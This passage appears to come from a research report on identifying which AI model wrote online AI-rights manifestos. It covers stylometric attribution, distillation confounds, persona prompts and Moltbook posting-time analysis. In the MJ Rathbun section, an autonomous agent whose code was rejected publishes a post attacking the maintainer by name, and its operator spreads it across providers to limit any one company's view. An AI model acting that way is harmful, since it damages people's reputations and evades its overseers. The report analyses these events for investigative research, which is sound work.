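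Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues reached 59.8% accuracy among four sizes of Qwen2.5, where chance is 25%. Modarres and colleagues compared pairs of Llama models, where chance is 50%, and reached between 61.4% and 72.1%. An analyst could therefore often trace a manifesto to the Llama family but would have little basis for saying which Llama model wrote it.

Two models can still differ in style after distillation, in which developers train one model (the student) on the output of the other (the teacher). Modarres and colleagues could tell a small Llama student from its teacher 74.6% of the time, a Gemma student 77.9% and a Mistral student 99.6%.

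They also examined LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and adds a small trained component to an existing model. They trained these components on mathematics problems and varied their strength. Stronger components made the altered model easier to tell from the original, but versions of Llama with neighbouring strengths were still almost indistinguishable. People who run a persona on an open-weight model could use LoRA to train it on old chat logs, and the result would no longer match the public model exactly. Nobody appears to have tested how much such training changes a model's fingerprint, and the results from mathematics problems are weak evidence about the effect of training on months of conversation with a "Flamebearer".

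### Attribution without a list of candidates

A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of models makes systematic errors when the true source isn't on the list. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on text from all but one of a group of models, then tested them on text from the model left out. The classifiers tended to attribute this text to ChatGPT. An AI rights manifesto from an unlisted model could therefore be wrongly counted as evidence that ChatGPT writes such manifestos.

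One remedy is to add an "unknown" category. Dietrich (2026) did this in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, a study of political analyses by Claude, GPT, Gemini and Mistral models. The unknown category contained texts by a Qwen model and a Llama model. On 24 political statements that were not in its training data, the classifier's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong attributions, was 0.978 out of 1. But it had trained on examples labelled "unknown", so the category worked much like a fifth candidate. A test of the open case would use texts from models that contributed nothing to the training data.

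Desai and colleagues came closer to the conditions of a crawl. They had 34 models from 11 labs write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces, 25 of each. Five frontier models then read one text at a time and tried to name the lab, family and exact model that had produced it, without a list of candidates.

| Model doing the attribution | Lab correct: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google texts | Lab correct: texts from the other eight labs | Exact model correct: all texts |
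|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The 99.8% is a true-positive rate, and precision may have been much lower. The overall scores imply that 13 of the 34 models came from the three labs, which gives about 975 texts from those labs and about 1,575 from the other eight. Fable 5.2 named the wrong lab for roughly 1,020 of the 1,575. If every one of those wrong answers was OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, only about 49% of its answers naming the three labs were correct. The percentage is higher if some of the wrong answers named another of the eight smaller labs.

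The proportion could be much better on the live web, because the largest labs' models probably produce most of the AI text there. Desai and colleagues chose their mix of models to cover many labs, not to match usage. But people who want a persona that no company can alter or withdraw have a reason to move it to an open-weight model, so rights claims may come from smaller labs' models more often than other AI text does.

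Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab instead, probably because models learn from the web what other models sound like, and the web contains little output from a recent release. Identifying the exact model may be more feasible for the Reddit manifestos of 2025, since ChatGPT 4o was public for a long time, although Desai and colleagues did not try to identify that model. For a post from 2026, naming Claude Opus 5.5 as the source would be close to a guess, even with good evidence that a Claude model wrote it.

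The attributing models also listed their reasons, which Desai and colleagues combined into a profile of each lab.

| Lab | Habits that the models cited |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hedged claims, aphorisms, gaps in the evidence pointed out, curly quotation marks, no comma before the last "and" in a list |
| Anthropic | Fair treatment of opposing views, dry wit, quiet endings, spaces around dashes |
| Google | Stacked adjectives, clichés, invented sources and quotations, a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks |

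Some of these clues are fragile. In one example, Fable 5.2 correctly identified Gemini 3 Flash as the author of a story, with 40% confidence, based partly on a mixture of curly and straight apostrophes. According to its answer, the stylistic habits alone could fit several models. Forum software that makes all apostrophes curly would erase that evidence. Other clues depend on the genre. Fair treatment of opposing views helps identify Claude in an opinion piece, but a manifesto may not mention any opposing view.

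### Why "reads like Claude" doesn't mean Claude wrote it

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the clearest example of misattribution. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and by GLM-5.3, another open-weight model. But for Moonshot's two previous releases, Fable 5.2 named the right company 93% and 77% of the time.

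Desai and colleagues connect this change to distillation. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu, which makes GLM, of training models on Claude's output, and a model trained that way would tend to write like Claude. Similarly, most texts by Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max were attributed to GPT, and Elon Musk has testified that his company xAI partly distilled OpenAI's models.

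A model that mistakes another model's text for Claude's may not recognise the text and may be naming a famous lab as a guess. Desai and colleagues checked whether the reasons given for each answer included the traits that set Claude apart. For most open-weight models that the three attributing models mistook for Claude, these traits were largely missing, which suggests a fallback guess. Texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did have them, including the dry wit, and had them far more often than texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical comparison of style found the same shift. Distillation is therefore a plausible cause, but similar style doesn't prove it, because Claude's prose is common on the web and a model could have picked up some of its habits from an ordinary crawl.

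The cause hardly matters to an investigator, because the label is wrong either way. Suppose Claude wrote 100 of the rights posts in a collection and Kimi K3 wrote another 100. Opus 5.5 would label about 98 of the first group and at least 89 of the second as Claude's, so only about 52% of those labels would be right. That figure would be about 27% if Kimi K3 had written 300 posts and about 96% if it had written five. The accuracy of a Claude label therefore depends on each model's share of the collection, which the investigator is trying to find out.

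The results for distilled models are consistent with the tests in which students were easy to tell from their teachers, because the classifier in those tests had hundreds of labelled texts from both models and only had to choose between the two. The frontier models had no examples of Kimi K3's output and no hint that it was a candidate. A researcher who suspects Kimi K3 could train a classifier to separate its output from Claude's on the same prompts. This might work well, but only for models that the researcher already suspects.

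Asking Claude whether it wrote a manifesto is not a reliable way to identify the source. In Dietrich's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose among four model names for each text without seeing any examples. It correctly identified 79.1% of its own texts, a higher share than for GPT's or Mistral's, which Dietrich takes as tentative evidence of self-recognition. But it also identified 96.9% of Gemini's, so special insight into its own writing does not explain the pattern.

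### Persona prompts

A persona changes the features that attribution relies on. Words and characters were the strongest single group of features in the tests by Modarres and colleagues, and a seed prompt supplies many of the words. For example, two users might paste the same seed prompt into ChatGPT and Claude and get spirals, flames and alchemical signs from both. A classifier trained on ordinary Claude replies and ChatGPT manifestos from Reddit would probably attribute both answers to ChatGPT, because only the ChatGPT texts in its training data mentioned flames.

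Sign-offs, call-signs and symbols that spread from one persona to another can cause the same error without any shared prompt. On Moltbook, agents can read and imitate each other directly.

The remedy is to make every candidate model write under the same conditions. The researcher would run each seed prompt and persona file through every model, then train the classifier on some personas and test it on others. Masking the shared vocabulary could also help. When Żatuchin masked brand names and all capitalised words, accuracy fell only from 97.84% to 97.72%. But the answers in that study contained plenty of formatting that the classifier could still use, which a manifesto in a plain-text file would lack.

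If the original prompt has survived, for example in a shared chat, researchers can use it to better remove the prompt's influence. Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight models' replies to a prompt and subtracted that average from each one, leaving the differences between the replies. This raised the embedding's accuracy from 66.0% to 83.8% on original text and from 41.9% to 59.4% on paraphrased and stripped text. The method requires a reply from every candidate model, including any that its developer has since withdrawn, and the last prompt alone can't reproduce a persona built up over months of chats.

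Dietrich's study comes closest to testing attribution under a role prompt. It used texts from a system that assesses political statements, and its results disproved an earlier conjecture that models would be hard to identify from short texts written in a fixed role. GPT-5.2, for instance, kept using the phrase "not verifiable as stated". But all the models shared one analytical prompt, which gave them a task but no name, history or mystical vocabulary. Holding the prompt constant also makes attribution easier, because any remaining difference must come from the model.

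A model can sometimes imitate a person's style closely enough to mislead attribution, at least when the same model does both jobs. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, then asked it who had written them. Of the 166 users it both knew well and could identify from their real comments, it named 74 as the author from at least one of two attempts at imitating them. No one has tested whether one chatbot can pass for another this way in rights claims, or what effect a long persona file has. Until someone does, researchers should not apply the figures for ordinary replies to persona posts.

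### A second model's rewrite and a person's edits

When Claude rewords a manifesto from ChatGPT, Claude becomes the source model, but a fingerprint may still point to ChatGPT. After a full rewrite, Modarres and colleagues could still identify the model that wrote the original text 71.9% of the time. In their other experiment, where models rewrote supplied texts, they identified the rewriting model only 35.9% of the time. The two experiments differ in several ways, but they suggest that the original model can be easier to identify than the one that rewrote its text. An investigator would then name the wrong source model, though the model named did write an earlier version of the text.

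The same weakness affects posts that people drafted themselves. If Claude lightly polishes a human essay, its few changes give a classifier little evidence of which model made them. A closed list of models has no option for text written mostly by a person, so the classifier will pick a model anyway. Researchers should test for machine authorship first and attribute only the texts that appear to be machine-written.

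No published test appears to measure how well model attribution survives human editing. Modarres and colleagues list it among the things their study doesn't fully cover. In their closest test, a language model paraphrased about a third of the sentences in each text, which lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 77.9%. A person who corrects a few lines of a manifesto might reduce accuracy about as little. But people tend to edit differently from a paraphrasing model. They delete headings, cut the closing flourish and replace phrases that sound artificial, and those may be the phrases that identified the model. In an experiment by Baumler and colleagues, edited text stayed closer to the model's style than to the editor's own. This is mildly encouraging, but the experiment compared AI style with personal style, not one AI model with another.

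## What posting patterns and operators' records reveal

A second model can reword a manifesto, and a person can cut the phrases that revealed its source, but neither edit changes when the text first appeared, which account posted it or what else that account posted. This evidence can also help determine whether a model came up with a claim or followed an instruction, which is rarely clear from the wording.

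### Release dates and first captures

A model can't have written a text that was online before the model existed. If a crawl captured a manifesto in March 2024, ChatGPT 4o did not write it, because OpenAI released that model in May 2024. The capture date is better evidence than the date printed on the page, which the poster can change. An investigator should look for the earliest capture in crawls and web archives, then check that it contains the same wording, because the text at an address can change.

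If a crawl first captured a post in June 2026, a model that didn't exist by then can't have written it. The text sometimes rules out older models too. A post that mentions Moltbook dates from January 2026 or later, so it can't have come from a model that its developer had completely withdrawn before then. This reasoning never rules out open-weight models, because people keep copies. Release dates are only approximate cutoffs, since staff and testers use models before the public does.

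Checking release dates doesn't catch the error when Claude Fable 5.2 mistakes a recent model for an older one from the same lab, as it usually did in the tests by Desai and colleagues. The older model was already available when the text appeared.

### Bursts and linked accounts

Posting times can link accounts even when their wording differs. Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that four Moltbook accounts had posted 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those collected up to 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Almost all of their dated comments came on a single day. Their comments varied more than those of ordinary agents, so a search for copied text could have missed the link. Li attributes the accounts to one operator, but acknowledges that the varied content could also point to several.

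Two agents could post much the same plea for rights without sharing an owner, so similar wording is weaker evidence of a link than it seems. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed 30,076 Moltbook agents and found that each agent's output became less varied over the weeks and slightly more like other agents' output. The case for a common owner is stronger if the posts appear within seconds of each other under names that differ only by a number. Li found 1,448 groups of accounts with names that fit this pattern, the largest with 167 members.

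Ownership records matter when counting claims to AI rights, because one person can run many agents. According to Li, the database that Moltbook left exposed showed about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents per account. At that ratio, a thousand agents claiming rights could belong to about a dozen people.

### Regular posting as a sign of autonomy

Li also used the timing of posts to check whether people were prompting the agents. Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent on a regular cycle called a heartbeat. Moltbook's instructions set the minimum interval at four hours. At each wake-up, the agent reads the forum, decides whether to post and goes dormant. A person can prompt an agent at any time, so Li expected prompting to make the timing of posts less regular.

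The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an account's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours between posts has a mean gap of 4 hours and a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.16. One with gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 11, 0.5 and 8 hours has the same mean but a CoV of 1.15. Li required at least five posts per account. Li excluded comments because agents may comment in response to others at any time.

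The data cover Moltbook's first fourteen days and include 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents. Only 9,838 of them had posted often enough to classify.

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Share of the 9,838 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

Li then traced six themes that had made headlines, including consciousness, hostility to humans and a crustacean religion, to the first post that used each theme's keywords. None began with a clearly autonomous account. The first post on consciousness, on 28 January, discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and came from an account with irregular timing. Consciousness posts fell from 10.2% of the total before a security shutdown to 4.0% afterwards. Every agent then needed a new access key, so Li reasoned that the theme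 had depended on people who didn't all return. Li concluded that the consciousness narrative was mainly human-driven.

### Problems with the inference

An operator could produce a CoV near zero by setting a timer to request a plea for rights every four hours. Li acknowledges this possibility but argues that keeping up such a rhythm takes sustained effort, even though the timer needs to be set only once.

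An autonomous agent can also look irregular. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, independently of what it did before. Its CoV is √(1 − *p*), which falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. An agent that posts at half of them has a CoV of 0.71, which Li counts as unclear. An agent that posts three times, one minute apart, at every wake-up has a CoV of about 1.4, and Li's method would class it as human-influenced.

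The shutdown itself could have had the same effect. Li's stated method removes only gaps shorter than one second, so the outage, which lasted about 68 hours by Li's start and end times, counts as a gap between posts. An agent that made 20 posts exactly four hours apart, except for one 68-hour gap, would have a CoV of about 1.9. Li may have classed some accounts as human-influenced only because they were active both before and after the outage.

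This weakens Li's main check on the method. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, and Li takes this to mean that human-operated agents returned first. But returning accounts had the outage in their records, and new accounts did not. Elsewhere Li reports that heartbeat agents resumed before people re-engaged, which is the opposite order, and that the outage lasted 44 hours. Both kinds of agent needed someone to enter a new key, so a fast return may show only that the owner was paying attention. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain.

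The evidence about where the themes began is thin too. Li could classify the first author for only four of the six themes. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The first agent to use a word such as "existence", one of Li's keywords for consciousness, may not have influenced the thousands of posts that followed. The drop after the shutdown also has other possible causes. Posts containing the phrase "my human" fell even more steeply, by a factor of 3.9, and Li attributes that fall to a disruption in the platform's topic suggestions.

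Li's results show that many accounts didn't post on a simple timer, and they are a good reason not to treat Moltbook's consciousness posts as spontaneous. But they don't establish that people prompted most of those posts. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) studied much of the same period and concluded that public traces alone aren't enough to distinguish human prompting from agent autonomy. The median account in their sample was active for only 2.5 minutes, too short to reveal any daily cycle.

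Lai and colleagues show that an agent can run on a regular schedule while its owner frequently steers it. They included only agents that ran on a regular schedule, by a looser test than Li's, then interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Of the 53, 50 had changed their agent's set-up, and about two-thirds said they made changes at least weekly. Some changes need not affect when an agent posts. For example, one owner spent long conversations introducing his agent to books that had influenced him, and another widened his agent's subject from food affordability to finance after noticing that its replies had become repetitive.

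The survey covered only owners whom the researchers could reach and whose agents stood out, so owners in general may intervene less. But if an owner gives an agent books on machine consciousness and the agent argues for its rights in a scheduled post a week later, the CoV of its posting intervals will make the post look autonomous, even though the books may have influenced it.

### The MJ Rathbun case

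An incident from February 2026 shows what more detailed records can add. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, describes it in a four-part blog series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in every code contribution, so when an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement, Shambaugh refused it.

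The agent's blog then carried a post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice, insecurity and gatekeeping. It said he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and called for projects to judge code on its merits, whether the contributor was human or AI. The post comes close to AI-authored self-advocacy, but it asks for equal treatment in one setting, not for moral status. The agent later posted an apology.

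Nobody knew at first who ran the agent. Shambaugh asked for help examining its activity on GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, and a reader named Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the data. The data showed 59 hours of continuous activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. The accusation appeared eight hours into this stretch. Shambaugh considered the pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

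One person could hardly have typed for 59 hours without sleep, so software very likely produced most of the activity. The data don't rule out that the operator sent a single message, say in the eighth hour. Willison (2026) pointed out that an OpenClaw agent might behave this way on its own, but that an operator could also easily prompt it while staying in full control. Shambaugh also tried a time-of-day analysis but learned little from it, because the agent often responded to other people and its activity seemed to follow the waking hours of users in the United States.

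The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the post and described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. Shambaugh published the main disclosures:

- The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between several models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything it did.
- The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, to set its own timed reminders and to blog frequently.
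- Day-to-day supervision consisted of messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me".
- The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, and said that the only response to the criticism afterwards was to tell the agent to act more professionally.

The operator also supplied the agent's SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, push back and not "stand down". An agent can edit its own SOUL.md, and the operator didn't know when the line about standing down was added.

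Much of this remains unverified. The operator was able to post on the agent's blog, which is good evidence of control over it, but Shambaugh notes that the rest of the account could be invented. He had no logs beyond the public GitHub activity. The operator's statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is probably missing a "not". The agent's testimony doesn't help, because in one comment it mentioned guidance from its operator and also claimed to have deployed itself. Shambaugh doesn't identify the model that wrote the post, so it is still unknown even though the operator cooperated.

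Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was posing as an AI. These are his personal judgements as the target of the attack. To support the last possibility, he cites Li's study as estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook activity, though he adds that the figure might reflect prompting. The 54% is actually the share of classifiable accounts with irregular timing.

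### Wording a claim and originating it

A model originates a claim it writes only if nobody supplied or requested the thesis. Shambaugh similarly regards it as self-evident that an AI generated and uploaded the text, but treats who prompted it as a separate question.

The table shows why timing can't settle who originated a claim.

| How the post came about | Who worded it | Who originated the claim | Likely timing |
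|---|---|---|---|
| An operator asks an agent for a plea for rights | Model | Operator | Irregular |
| An operator schedules the same request every four hours | Model | Operator | Regular |
| The persona file tells the agent that AIs deserve rights | Model | Whoever wrote that line | Regular |
| The platform suggests discussing life as an agent, and the agent argues for rights | Model | Model, on a suggested topic | Regular |
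| A person posts an essay through the agent's account | Person | Person | Irregular |

The fourth row has a basis in Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents "start a discussion about AI/agent life". Even an agent whose owner never mentioned the subject therefore had a prompt to write about it.

In the Rathbun case, the published personality file contains nothing about discrimination against AIs. If the file is genuine and the operator's account is true, the combative tone came partly from the file, and the model introduced the complaint of prejudice after the refusal. But the operator said the agent had spent time on Moltbook, where it could have read similar complaints. If the operator secretly asked for a post about discrimination, the claim was the operator's idea and the model only worded it.

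### Which records a crawl contains

A crawl preserves some of this evidence, but seldom enough to reconstruct an account's behaviour.

| Evidence | In a crawl? | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| Latest possible date of writing | Yes, from the capture date | Earlier captures in other archives |
| Exact posting time | Sometimes, in the page | Platform |
| Near-identical posts | Yes, if it captured their pages | Platform, including deleted posts |
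| Full account history | Usually only fragments | Platform |
| Shared ownership of accounts | Rarely | Platform |
| Persona file and its past versions | Only if someone published them | Operator |
| Prompts, and the model behind each post | Rarely, for example in a shared chat | Operator or provider |

Missing pages also distort the timing statistic. If an account posts exactly every four hours and a crawl captures a random quarter of its posts, the CoV of the gaps between captured posts is about √(1 − 0.25), or 0.87, and the account no longer looks regular. Researchers measuring posting cycles should therefore collect the account's history from the platform. Through Moltbook's public API, Price and colleagues could get the author, time and community of each post. They could get at most 100 comments per post, and no deeper replies or voters' names.

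A crawl can also miss one side of a dispute. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI scraping, so a crawl might contain the agent's accusation without his reply.

An operator can fill some of these gaps, but the investigator has to check the operator's identity and records. Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. That would prove control of the account but not what the operator had told the agent, so he also wanted the history of its SOUL.md. Dated versions could show when the instruction not to stand down appeared, and session logs could show whether the operator or the agent added it. An operator could alter both, so the providers' records would be stronger evidence of which model wrote the post and what prompt it received.
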